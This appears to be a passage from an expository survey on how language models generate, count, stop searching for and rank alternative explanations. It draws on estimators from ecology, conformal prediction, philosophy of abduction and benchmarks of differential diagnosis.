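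In the earlier example, two correct explanations have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong answer has 50%. With R = 2, the scores of the correct explanations rise at rates of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the rarer one gains faster. After one step of size 1, their probabilities are about 45% and 37%. The ratio between them has fallen from 1.50 to 1.23, whereas ordinary training raised it to 1.58. The probabilities settle when each correct explanation has 50%.

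Sinha and colleagues then trained language models on HypoSpace's three tasks with this method, with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with FlowRL, another method designed to preserve variety. Coverage afterwards was:

| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Boolean formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| FlowRL | 13% | 27% | 11% |
| Reward divided by frequency | 44% | 90% | 61% |

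These are large gains, although the 44% is the best result from 15 combinations of settings, and the others ranged from 18% to 42%. Small groups of practice answers did worst. In a group of four, even an answer that appears only once makes up a quarter of the group, so its reward can be at most four times as high. An explanation that never appears in a group still gets no reward.

D'Aliberti and colleagues address part of this problem by saving one example of each distinct correct answer the first time it appears. They then train the model equally on all the saved answers for a problem, including any it no longer produces. On moderately hard graph-colouring problems, this raised the effective number of distinct solutions from 1.04 to 1.55 for a model with half a billion parameters. Across five tasks, equal training also produced about 0.3 more distinct solutions per eight answers than training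 on the saved answers in proportion to how often they had appeared.

They also tested whether the extra solutions were useful when circumstances changed. They removed an option from each problem, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of four correct answers still worked. For graph colouring, the chance that at least one still worked was 20 percentage points higher with the saved answers than without them. For algebra problems, where training had produced almost no extra variety, the chance was about the same either way. This method can only preserve solutions that the model has found at least once.

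Xu and colleagues train a model on more varied solutions. They collect solutions from several models, then choose a small set for each problem by repeatedly adding the solution with the most features not yet covered. During training, they also add random noise to the model's internal representation of a few special markers in the prompt, so that the model can learn to link different noise to different solutions. A user can then change the noise to get different answers.

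In story writing, this method gave about as much variety as verbalized sampling, with quality scores 6 to 9 points higher. Adding the same noise to a model that had not trained with it increased variety but reduced quality by 3 to 7 points. The method also helped on some problems with checkable answers. On one mathematics competition, a model solved 23% of the problems within 64 attempts, compared with 10% after ordinary fine-tuning.

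All these training methods depend on a definition of when two answers differ. If the definition counts rewordings as new explanations, the model can earn its reward by rewording. A rise in measured variety is therefore convincing only if a separate test, such as comparing what the explanations predict, also shows more distinct explanations.

### Letting a solver combine the causes

Many explanations combine the same few causes, and language models are unreliable at listing combinations. In a hybrid method, the model proposes the abducibles and the rules that connect them to the observation, a person checks these, and a solver lists every combination that qualifies.

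Suppose a model proposes six causes for the dead web page:

- the router is off;
- the provider has an outage;
- the laptop has a wrong address record;
- the site's server is down;
- a browser extension blocks the site;
- the site has blocked the household's internet address.

If six hypotheses are all compatible and each is enough by itself to explain the observation, then all 2⁶ − 1 = 63 non-empty combinations of them are explanations. A solver can check them exhaustively and report the 6 minimal ones. Sampling independently from a language model would take about 298 draws on average to find all 63, even if every combination were equally likely.

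The solver can also apply new facts exactly. If another site loads on the laptop, the first two causes are impossible and 15 combinations remain. If a friend elsewhere can open the original site, its server is not down, which leaves 7 combinations of the last three causes.

A program produced HypoSpace's answer keys by listing every valid explanation, including the causal graphs that GPT-5 missed, which shows how well a solver can do its part. But Chen and colleagues had fixed the vocabulary and the rules in advance, so the answer keys do not show how well a model would supply them.

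The solver can't find a cause that the model never named, however thoroughly it searches. Suppose the real cause is a damaged cookie, a small file that the site has stored in the browser. Adding this seventh cause would give 127 combinations, so the list of 63 omits just over half of them, but only one of the seven minimal explanations. A wrong rule can also make the solver miss explanations. If the model writes that the browser extension blocks every site, the fact that the second site loads will seem to rule out the extension, and the final list will shrink from 7 combinations to 3.

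It therefore makes sense to search widely for causes, by asking several models or asking about one part of the system at a time, and to let the solver combine them. Some omissions will become apparent later. If the user turns off the extension, corrects the address record and connects through a different network, and the page still fails, every combination of the six causes has been ruled out. The solver then finds no explanation, which proves that a cause is missing, a rule is wrong or a recorded fact is false.

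## Estimating what is still missing and deciding when to stop

Measuring coverage requires a list of every explanation that fits, and outside benchmarks there usually isn't one. But a user who has sampled a model many times can count how often each explanation came up. If nearly every new sample repeats an old one, there are few new explanations left that the model produces easily. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught, and several of their methods also work on samples from a language model.

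### The chance that the next sample is new

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next sample will be a new explanation is the number of explanations seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If 100 samples include 12 explanations that came up only once, that chance is about 12%. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, after developing it with Alan Turing during wartime codebreaking.

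To see why, suppose each sample returns a particular explanation with probability p. The probability that N samples don't return it and the next one does is p(1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that a given one of the N samples returns it and the other N − 1 don't is p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Summed over all explanations, the first expression is the probability that the next sample returns a new explanation, and the second is the expected share of the N samples whose explanation appears only once. For rare explanations, the two expressions are almost equal.

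The estimate does not depend on the number of possible explanations. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that it is accurate for large samples even if there are infinitely many species, which is reassuring when explanations can use any words in the language. But 100 samples is not large. A worst-case error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) works out at ±52 percentage points for 100 samples and ±5 points for 10,000, at 95% confidence. The usual large-sample approximation gives a narrower range, about 4% to 20% if 12 explanations came up once and 4 came up twice in 100 samples.

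The samples also have to be independent, so each should come from a new session. A model that can see its earlier answers avoids repeating them, so almost every answer appears only once.

Many explanations can still be missing when the chance of finding a new one is low. Suppose again that five explanations have 99% of the probability and another 95 share the remaining 1%. After 100 samples, a user has typically found six of the 100 explanations, one of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate is then 1%, which is correct, although 94 explanations are still missing.

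### A lower bound on the number missing

The Chao1 estimator, which Anne Chao introduced in 1984, estimates how many explanations are missing. If f₁ explanations came up once and f₂ twice, at least about f₁²/(2f₂) have not come up. With 12 seen once and 4 seen twice, this gives 144/8 = 18 missing explanations. If the 100 samples contained 30 different explanations, there are at least about 48 in total, and coverage is at most about 63%.

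The formula is exact, on average, when all explanations are equally likely. If each explanation is expected to appear λ times in the sample, the chances that it appears zero, one and two times are roughly e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2, and the square of the second divided by twice the third equals the first. When explanations differ in probability, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the formula can only come out too low. With 100 equally likely explanations and 100 samples, about 37 explanations come up once and 18.5 twice, so the formula gives 37, almost exactly the number missing. In the uneven example, one explanation comes up once and usually none comes up twice, so the formula would divide by zero. A corrected version, f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), gives 0 when 94 explanations are missing.

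Hajič and Moss (2025), in *Knowing when to stop*, applied Chao's method to a catalogue of medieval Gregorian chant. Its 241 manuscripts of music for the Divine Office contain 25,805 different chants, and Hajič and Moss estimate that at least 20,661 more exist, so the catalogue covers at most 56%. The number of manuscripts was a poor guide to coverage. Thirteen manuscripts covered at most 90% of one type of verse, while 29 covered at most 20% of another. Hajič and Moss counted how many manuscripts contained each chant and ignored repeats within a manuscript. The same precaution makes sense for language models, where three mentions of the router in one answer should count as one suggestion.

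### Comparing two lists

Capture–recapture needs only two lists from separate sources. Suppose one model gives 30 valid explanations, another gives 25, and 15 are on both lists. The second model found 15 of the first model's 30, so it seems to find about half of all valid explanations. Its 25 should then be about half of the total, which makes the total about 50. Together the lists contain 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 explanations, so about 10 are missing.

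This assumes the models are independent, meaning that an explanation one model has found is no more likely than any other to be on the second model's list. Sources that tend to find the same explanations violate this assumption. Suppose there are 100 explanations, 40 obvious and 60 obscure, and each of two models finds any obvious one with probability 70% and any obscure one with probability 5%. Each list will have about 31 explanations, and about 20 will be on both. The estimated total is then 49, of which the user has found 42, so coverage seems to be 86% when it is really 42%. Language models share habits, as the poems with "light" in them showed, so an estimate from two of them is best treated as a minimum too.

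The estimate can also be too high. If a user asks one model for faults in the laptop and another for faults in the network, the lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give far too large a total. Dividing up the search is a good way to find explanations, but it makes the estimate unreliable. Counting two wordings of the same explanation as different explanations also raises the estimate, because it reduces the overlap.

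### How much the estimates depend on the sampler

Good–Turing, Chao1 and capture–recapture all estimate what the samplers can produce. None of them can detect an explanation that no source would ever give, and an explanation isn't true or even plausible just because a model suggests it often.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used Chao1 to estimate how many short instructions improve a model's performance on a task. For the same set of questions, the estimate was 337 when a small model proposed the instructions and 1,061 when a much stronger model did. Leaving out one of the small model's three sampling runs changed its estimate to between 159 and 498. The test for duplicates affected the estimates at least as much. When two instructions had to share at least half their words to count as the same, nearly every new one seemed different,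 and the estimates had no clear limit. When sharing a quarter of their words was enough, the estimates for five tasks were between about 191 and 550.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller procedure called KnowSum. It samples a model, removes invalid answers, groups the rest by meaning, and then predicts how many new items would appear in a much larger sample. Invalid answers need to be removed before the prediction because they are often one-offs and would inflate the estimate. Li and colleagues asked nine models to name mathematical theorems and human diseases, checked the answers against reference databases, and extrapolated to 100 times as many answers. GPT-4o named fewer theorems than GPT-3.5 (702 against 868), but its estimated total was higher (1,189 against 1,064).

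Li and colleagues report that models typically output 20–50% of their knowledge. In the counts of theorems and diseases, however, the share ranged from 19% to 100% and was above half in 21 of 36 cases. Some of the estimated totals are also inconsistent. The estimate for Mistral-7B was 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 for all diseases. Two other models' totals for theorems and mathematical concepts had the same problem. An extrapolation to 100 times the sample size depends heavily on a few rare items, so the result is a rough estimate at best.

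With very few samples, even a rough total is hard to get. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) use about ten answers from a model to estimate how many different meanings its answers can have. If a few meanings are common and the rest rare, as is typical of words, they expect ten answers to miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four. They start from a Good–Turing formula that multiplies the number of meanings found by n/(n − f₁), where n is the number of answers and f₁ is the number of meanings found only once. If all ten answers differ in meaning, the formula divides by zero, and this is also when the most meanings are probably missing.

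### Guarantees from past cases

Conformal prediction uses a record of earlier questions to give a guarantee about the next one. Suppose we have 99 questions with known answers and record how many samples a model needs to answer each one correctly. We sort these counts and take the 90th smallest. If a new question comes from the same source, its count is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chosen number of samples will therefore be enough with a probability of at least 90%.

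*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a stopping rule. The program samples one answer at a time, discards any that is too similar to one it has kept or to which the model gave too low a probability, and stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. The method sets all three thresholds using calibration questions with known answers. It then guarantees, with 95% confidence that the calibration questions were not misleading, that the set will contain at least one acceptable answer for, say, 90% of new questions.

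If an idealised model is known to have a 30% chance of answering acceptably each time, seven samples contain an acceptable answer at least 90% of the time, since the chance that all seven fail is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the method needs calibration.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per question. The average failure rate never exceeded the chosen limit. On the trivia questions, the sets produced by stopping rules that used the model's own probabilities averaged less than half the size of those produced by taking a fixed number of samples.

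The guarantee depends on three conditions. New questions must come from the same population as the calibration questions, so a method calibrated on home networks offers no guarantee for hospital networks. Someone must be able to judge which answers are acceptable. And the model must produce an acceptable answer often enough within the sampling limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that if a correct answer appears among the samples for only 70% of the calibration questions, methods of this kind cannot validly guarantee more than 70%. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which also guarantees at least one acceptable answer, acknowledges that for some questions the samples contain none. The 90% is also an average over questions, so a method could succeed almost always on easy questions and fail regularly on hard ones.

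*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) gets around the 70% limit by allowing the set to include a label called "Everything Else", which stands for every answer the model has not given. A set with this label always contains the right answer but is much less useful, so the method tries to include the label as rarely as possible. It uses the Good–Turing estimate as the label's probability. The table compares this method with Quach and colleagues' method and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, at the same average number of samples, and gives the share of sets that needed the label.

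| Task | Target | Noorani and colleagues | SCOPE-Gen | Quach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying shapes from drawing code | 60% | 7% | 38% | 40% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 16% | 61% | 70% |
| Working out dates | 70% | 25% | 51% | 32% |

For the comparison, Noorani and colleagues added such a label to the other two methods, which were not designed to use one. The models were also small and from 2024 or earlier. Still, the method met its target on all three tasks, including one where the target was 95%.

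### One acceptable answer or all of them

None of these methods guarantees that the set contains every acceptable answer. If any explanation that fits the facts of the dead web page counts as acceptable, a list containing only "the router is off" already meets the guarantee, and the user may still be missing five others. The guarantee is more useful if "acceptable" means the true cause. A help desk could calibrate the method on past faults whose causes it eventually confirmed, and the resulting list would contain the true cause in, say, 90% of similar cases. It could still omit many plausible explanations that happened to be false. The confirmed cases may also be easier than the unsolved ones, for which nobody knows whether the list contained the true cause.

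In principle, the calibration technique that Quach and colleagues use could guarantee a limit on the share of explanations that a set misses, because it can limit any measure of error. It would require a complete list of explanations for each calibration problem. Solvers can supply such lists for artificial problems like HypoSpace's, but the guarantee would then apply only to new problems of the same kind.

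Other conformal work limits false statements. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, steer a model toward answers whose claims all score highly, and keep the expected error below a chosen level. The model may decline to answer, which counts as no error. This could be useful for checking a list of explanations, but it does not help with coverage, because a system that always declined would meet the guarantee.

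### Explanations that nobody has thought of

Even the most thorough sampling is open to van Fraassen's objection that the best explanation found may be only "the best of a bad lot". In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen, grant for the sake of argument that the best explanation of the evidence is generally true. Even then, inference to the best explanation needs the further premise that the true explanation is among those people have come up with. A high coverage estimate doesn't supply this premise, because it concerns only the explanations the sources could have produced.

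Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* sorts the replies into two groups. Revisionary replies, such as Davey's restriction on the rule of inference, accept that the rule has to change. Reactionary replies hold that the objection is mistaken, for example because it would count equally against every other form of inference. Even if inference to the best explanation is no worse than other kinds of reasoning, that is of little help to someone with a list of explanations, because the true cause may still be missing from it.

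The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford added a historical argument in the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when nobody had yet conceived of serious alternatives that fitted the evidence equally well. Stanford infers that the same is probably true of today's fundamental theories. An earlier example is Mercury's orbit, which departed from prediction. In 1859, after the discovery of Neptune, Leverrier proposed another unseen planet to explain it, but astronomers searched and never found one. The explanation turned out to be general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, so even a very large survey of astronomers in 1859 would have missed it.

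One criticism of Stanford's argument is that even if individual scientists fail to think of an alternative, the scientific community as a whole may not. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) examines two replies to this criticism, finds both inadequate, and adds that Stanford has not shown that today's theories are likely to have such alternatives. According to *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023), Juha Saatsi objects that the argument is less new than it looks, because it still relies on underdetermination and on the older argument from the failure of past theories. Chakravartty (2016) replies that the argument may not work against more selective realists, who accept only part of a theory. Magnus (2009) thinks the problem reveals something important about science, because it explains why science falls short when it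 does.

The criticism about communities matters most for a user of language models. A community whose members think differently can find ideas that each member would miss. Models trained on much the same text may be more like one scientist than a community, and the user can't rely on any of them to produce an idea that is absent from that text.

The argument is stronger for some problems than for others. Stanford accepts that in everyday matters people can often think of all the relevant alternatives. The causes of a web page failing to load are mostly familiar, and if a list leaves one out, someone probably knows it. With a new disease or an anomaly in physics, it is much more likely that nobody has yet thought of the right explanation, as was once true of Mercury's orbit.

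### Keeping "none of these" on the list

A "none of these" entry reminds the user that the list may be incomplete, and its probability keeps the others from being too high. Suppose three causes seem to have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the user reserves 20% for unlisted causes, these become 48%, 24% and 8%. A test then rules out the first cause, and its result was equally likely under all the others, listed or not. "None of these" rises to 20/52, or about 38%, and the second cause rises to 24/52, or about 46%. Without the entry, the second cause would have risen to 75%.

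The probability that the true cause is missing from the list is hard to calculate from first principles. Bayes' rule requires the chance of the observation if none of the listed causes is true, and, as Douven objects, this catch-all hypothesis makes no definite predictions. A user can estimate the probability in other ways.

Noorani and colleagues use the Good–Turing estimate, which is accurate if the model generates each cause about as often as that cause is true. They derive the method from this assumption, but calibrate on known answers so that the guarantee holds even when the assumption fails. Without calibration, the estimate can be badly off. For example, a model that outputs the router as the cause in 99% of sessions will have a Good–Turing estimate near zero, even if the router is the cause in only half of all cases.

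A track record is better evidence where one exists. If a help desk listed possible causes in the same way for 40 faults that it later solved, and 3 of the lists omitted the true cause, the miss rate is 7.5%. A common adjustment for small numbers adds one to the misses and two to the cases, which gives 4/42, or about 10%. It also keeps the estimate above zero after a short run of successes, giving about 2% for 40 faults with no misses. For a new kind of problem there is no record, so the user can only estimate the probability by judgement and say so.

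### A stopping rule

Simple stopping rules often end a search too early. GEAR ends a run after three bad candidates, which keeps an experiment manageable but would be weak evidence that a list is complete. If each sample has a 12% chance of being new, three samples in a row will all be repeats 68% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 5%, a user needs a batch of 59 independent samples with nothing new, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes a batch of 299. The user should fix the batch size in advance, because trying batch after batch until one contains nothing new gives more opportunities to stop by luck.

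A stopping rule also has to suit the purpose of the search. Noorani and colleagues stop sampling when another sample would barely reduce the chance of finding something new. They estimate the reduction as 2f₂/n², where n is the number of samples and f₂ is the number of explanations seen exactly twice. With 4 such explanations in 100 samples, the reduction is 0.08 percentage points per sample. This rule makes sense for spreading a limited budget over many questions. But the reduction is also close to zero when almost every sample is new, because hardly anything has come up twice, and someone who wants a full list should then keep going. By contrast, Hajič and Moss took a steady rate of discovery as a reason to continue. About 5% of the chants that cataloguers added between 1993 and 2020 were new, with no sign of a decline.

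A claim that a list is complete enough should therefore state what counted as an explanation, where the candidates came from, how many new ones were still appearing, and how likely it is that the true one is missing. For the dead web page, a help desk might write:

| Part of the rule | Statement |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Faults that someone could repair or wait out. Two count as the same if the same action would fix both. |
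| Sources | Two models from different developers, each asked in 100 new sessions, and a network technician. |
| Yield | The models found 8 and 7 valid causes, 6 of them shared, which suggests at least 9 in total. All 9 are on the list. A final batch of 59 sessions added none. |
| Residual risk | "None of these" has a probability of 10%, based on 3 misses in 40 solved cases. If every listed repair fails, the search resumes with a new source. |

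The acceptable residual risk depends on how much harm a missed explanation could cause. A help desk can accept a 10% risk, because a customer whose page still fails will call back. Air crash investigators may not get a second chance before another aircraft with the same fault takes off, so they have reason to keep searching long after new explanations have become rare.

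## Ranking the explanations and deciding how many to keep

Explanations have to be ranked because nobody can test nine of them at once. A help desk has to try one repair first, and a doctor has to choose which diseases to test for today. The ranking also determines which explanations are cut when someone shortens the list, and a cut explanation is as easy to miss as one that nobody thought of.

### Four grounds for ranking

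Harman was vague about what makes one explanation better than another. Salimi and colleagues report in their survey that he named simplicity, plausibility, explanatory scope and freedom from ad hoc elements, but declined to spell out what these are. In practice a ranking can use:

- the explanation's probability, given the observations;
- the number of assumptions it makes;
- its scope, meaning how many of the observations it accounts for;
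- its coherence, meaning how well its parts fit with each other and with the background knowledge.

These grounds often produce different rankings. For Peng and Reggia's patient, the explanation with two disorders was about 300 times more likely than the explanation with only one.

Scope and probability can disagree too. Suppose the web page fails on an evening when the lights in the house flicker. Faulty wiring would cause both, while a server failure would explain only the page. Say the server is down on 5% of evenings and the wiring is faulty on 0.2%. If the lights flicker on 10% of evenings anyway, a server failure with an ordinary flicker has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, which is higher than the 0.2% for faulty wiring. If they flicker on only 1% of evenings, that figure falls to 0.05% and faulty wiring is four times as probable. Wide scope therefore counts for more when the extra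 observation would otherwise be rare.

Coherence matters when an explanation has several parts. If a provider outage and a switched-off router each have a probability of 1% and are unrelated, the pair has a probability of 0.01%. If half of all outages come from power cuts that also switch off the router, the pair has a probability of 0.5%, which is fifty times as high, although the explanation still contains two assumptions.

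In these examples, the other three grounds are rough ways of estimating probability without the numbers. But probability can't be the only ground, because it favours vague explanations such as "the patient is ill".

In 2024 Dalal and colleagues published IBE-Eval, a method for scoring explanations on grounds like these. *AbductionBench*, by Salimi and colleagues, lists IBE-Eval's criteria as consistency, parsimony, coherence and uncertainty. The list omits scope, which matters when there are several observations to explain.

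### Explaining more with fewer assumptions

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether language models find explanations that cover many observations with few assumptions. Their benchmark, InAbHyD, uses invented categories arranged in a tree, with some of the facts left out. In one problem, David and Brian are sorples, all sorples are dropants, all dropants are gompers, and Angela is a gomper. All three are "rainy", and the best explanation is that every gomper is rainy.

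A model could also answer that every dropant is rainy and that Angela is rainy. This explains all three observations, so it counts towards *weak accuracy*, but not towards *strong accuracy*, which requires the simplest answer. A third score, quality, is zero if any observation is left unexplained. Otherwise it is the average number of times the proofs of the observations use each assumption, divided by the same average for the simplest answer. The simplest answer here is the gomper rule, which is used three times. The two-part answer uses the dropant rule twice and the assumption about Angela once, an average of 1.5, so it scores 0.5. Repeating the three observations as assumptions scores 1/3.

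With a single missing fact and the shallowest tree, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. Problems with several missing facts were much harder. When the tree grew from one level to two, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for all the models in that comparison except GPT-4o, even though the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. On the deepest trees, all of them still explained every observation at least 20% of the time, but they rarely found the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better. Their weak accuracy was often close to perfect on shallow trees, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew. The most common error at every depth was adding unnecessary assumptions.

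People mostly agree with the quality score. Sun and Saparov asked three annotators to choose the best of three explanations for each of 100 problems. Choosing by score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for choosing by length and 33% for guessing.

The link to probability is weaker. Sun and Saparov justify the score by assuming that a theory with fewer assumptions has a higher prior probability. But if every gomper is rainy, then every dropant is rainy and so is Angela. The two-part answer is true whenever the one-part answer is, so it can't be less probable. Their assumption makes sense only if the theories are rival accounts of how the facts came about, rather than statements that could both be true. Someone who wants to predict whether the next gomper is rainy has good reason to prefer the simpler, general rule, even though it is no more probable than the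 two-part answer.

This benchmark and HypoSpace measure different kinds of simplicity, so these results need not conflict with HypoSpace, where the models favoured formulas with few operators. "Every dropant is rainy" is as simple in form as "every gomper is rainy". A model can write only short statements and still use too many of them, because each one covers only part of the evidence. To find the general rule, the model has to compare all the observations and move up the tree until one kind includes all three individuals.

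A ranking should therefore compare whole explanations, since each statement may look good by itself. Dropping unneeded parts won't improve the two-part answer, which is already minimal, so the user has to ask whether one new assumption could replace several old ones. Worked examples may also help. When Sun and Saparov put eight solved problems of the same depth in the prompt, strong accuracy and quality improved on the deeper trees.

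### What a cut can cost

One way to shorten a list is to keep the most probable explanations until their total probability reaches a threshold, much as Peng and Reggia proposed. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, exactly one of four explanations is true, and their probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The first three add up to 0.95, so this method drops the fourth.

Then a new observation arrives, with a probability of 0.9 if the fourth explanation is true and 0.02 if any of the others is. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's previous probability by the probability of the observation under that explanation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The fourth gets 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the other three together get 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The fourth now has a probability of 0.045/0.064, or about 70%.

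| Explanation | Before | After, if all four are kept | After, if the fourth was dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 19% | 63% |
| Second | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| Third | 10% | 3% | 11% |
| Fourth | 5% | 70% | not listed |

To the user who discarded the other explanations, the observation seems to change nothing, because it is equally improbable under all three that remain. This improbability is only weak evidence that an explanation is missing, since any sufficiently detailed observation is improbable under every explanation.

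The same arithmetic can be used to choose the cutoff. An explanation with probability p becomes more probable than all the others combined if a new observation is more than (1 − p)/p times as probable under it as under them. This ratio is 19 for p = 5% and 99 for p = 1%. The ratio for the observation in the example was 45, so a user who expects evidence that strong should keep every explanation with a probability above 1/46, or about 2%.

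Ranking should also account for the harm of missing an explanation. If a patient has a 60% chance of a cold and a 5% chance of a disease that would kill them within a day, the doctor should test for the disease first. A user can also stop working on an explanation without deleting it. Keeping the fourth explanation on a reserve list, with its probability, would have taken almost no effort and avoided the error.

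In an early experiment, *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions*, researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5 forty published hospital cases and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. The list included the right one in 17 cases. When they asked the model to narrow the list to the most likely diagnosis, it discarded the right one in 6 of those 17.

### Lists of possible diseases

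Doctors already rank explanations in a differential diagnosis, a short list of diseases that could plausibly account for a patient's condition. Scoring such a list for completeness requires a reference list as well as the true disease. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) provides both for about 1.3 million synthetic patients.

To create each patient, a program drew an age, a sex, a region and one of 49 diseases, then symptoms and a medical history to match. The researchers gave all this evidence to a commercial rule-based diagnostic system, which returned a list of diseases with scores. They converted the scores to probabilities and used the result as the reference list.

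The reference list is one program's estimate of what is plausible, so it isn't an admissible set in the strict sense. Fansi Tchango and colleagues discarded any patient whose true disease the system had missed. They also deleted diseases outside the 49, which removed an average of 1.8 diseases per patient, along with about 10% of the probability.

The true disease comes first for more than 70% of the patients. One exception is a 79-year-old woman with chest pain that gets worse with exertion. Her list has seven diseases, starting with unstable angina at 26%. Her true disease, a collapsed lung, is last at 6%. The six above it add up to 94%, so a cutoff at 90% total probability would have removed it, and so would keeping only the top five.

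Two scores compare a predicted list with the reference list. Recall measures coverage as the share of the reference list that the prediction includes, and precision is the share of the prediction that is on the reference list. If a doctor suggests four diseases for this patient and three are among the seven on the patient's reference list, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/7. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.55 here. Before scoring, Fansi Tchango and colleagues remove every disease with a probability of 1% or less from both lists.

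A diagnostic program can almost always include the true disease and still miss most of the reference list. Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained one program to predict only the true disease. Its lists included that disease 99.97% of the time and had a precision of 99%, but their recall was only 22%. Training a second program on the full reference lists raised its recall from 22% to 85% and lowered its precision from 99% to 88%.

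In *H-DDx*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast when 22 language models listed five possible diseases for each of 730 DDXPlus patients. The true disease was among the five for 61% to 84% of patients, depending on the model. The lists as a whole scored only 0.29 to 0.37 on a version of F1 that gives partial credit for related diseases, such as another respiratory infection when the patient has influenza. A small medical model, MediPhi, ranked 20th at including the true disease but second on this score.

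The scores are low partly because the list length is fixed, and five diseases can't match a reference list of ten. Partial credit suits some purposes better than others. A related disease may lead the doctor to the right tests, but for someone who needs a complete list, the right disease is still missing.

### The right disease among the first ten

Most studies on real cases have only the final diagnosis to check against, so they report top-10 accuracy, the share of cases in which that diagnosis is among the first ten on the list. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested AMIE, a language model adapted for diagnosis, on 302 difficult published cases. Twenty clinicians also listed possible diagnoses for these cases, first without help and then with either search tools alone or search tools and AMIE.

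| Source of the list | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29% | 59% |
| Clinicians without help | 16% | 34% |
| Clinicians with search tools | 24% | 45% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25% | 52% |

AMIE kept its lead over unaided clinicians even when its lists were no longer than theirs. It gave ten diagnoses and the clinicians gave a median of six, but its accuracy was still 59% when McDuff and colleagues cut each of its lists to the length of the clinician's. Clinicians occasionally dropped the right diagnosis from their lists after getting help. Those who used AMIE added it in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, while those who used search tools added it in 37 and dropped it in 12.

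High top-10 accuracy means that a system's ten suggestions often include the disease the patient turns out to have, but it doesn't measure whether they cover all the plausible diseases. If eight diseases fit a patient's symptoms, and the list contains the true one and nine that don't fit, it counts as a success even though it omits seven plausible diseases.

McDuff and colleagues therefore also asked expert raters to compare each list with one of their own. The raters judged that 55% of AMIE's lists contained every reasonable candidate. The true share may be lower, because a rater would not notice a disease that was missing from both lists.

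A list of ten may also be too short. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, counted the diagnoses that doctors discussed in 75 published hospital cases and found an average of 16.8. Ten diagnoses could cover at most about 60% of a discussion of that length. But a longer list is not always better. GPT-3.5 gave 30 diagnoses on average and had the right one in its first three in 24% of cases, while GPT-4 gave about 15 and had the right one in its first three in 42%.

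Later models found the final diagnosis more often. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), o1-preview's list included it in 78% of 143 difficult published cases and put it first in 52%. Models still have more difficulty weighing the alternatives. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models, which averaged 67% for the diagnosis and 44% for their reasoning about rival diagnoses. Every model scored lowest on this reasoning, including Claude Opus 4.6, the best overall.

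### Explanations that can be true together

A ranking whose probabilities add up to 100% assumes that only one explanation is true. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning Exploiting Mutually Exclusive Explanations* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) builds a related assumption into a training method called LiPoR. The method is designed to train a model without labels for which explanations are plausible, because people often disagree about this. In one earlier study, five annotators disagreed on 62% of 1,365 explanations.

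LiPoR trains a model to give the outcome of a story a high probability, given its beginning and the candidate explanations. With that objective alone, the model learned to treat all the candidates as equally good, so LiPoR adds a penalty when their probabilities are too evenly spread. The penalty applies when the entropy of the probabilities exceeds ln m, its value when m explanations are equally probable. The researchers choose m, the number of explanations they expect to be plausible. On ART's selection task, where m is 1, the penalty raised accuracy from 57% to 72%. A model trained with labels reached 86%.

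The assumption suits ART because each problem has exactly one right option. It fits other datasets less well. In an example from one of them, the outcome is that a family is enjoying a world's fair. "People from all over the world are gathered in the area" and "the people buy cotton candy from a booth" both support this, and both can be true. For datasets like this, Zhao and colleagues assumed that half of the candidates were plausible. The penalty still helped, by 0.5 to 15 percentage points, but it would push the model to reject good candidates if all four for a story were good.

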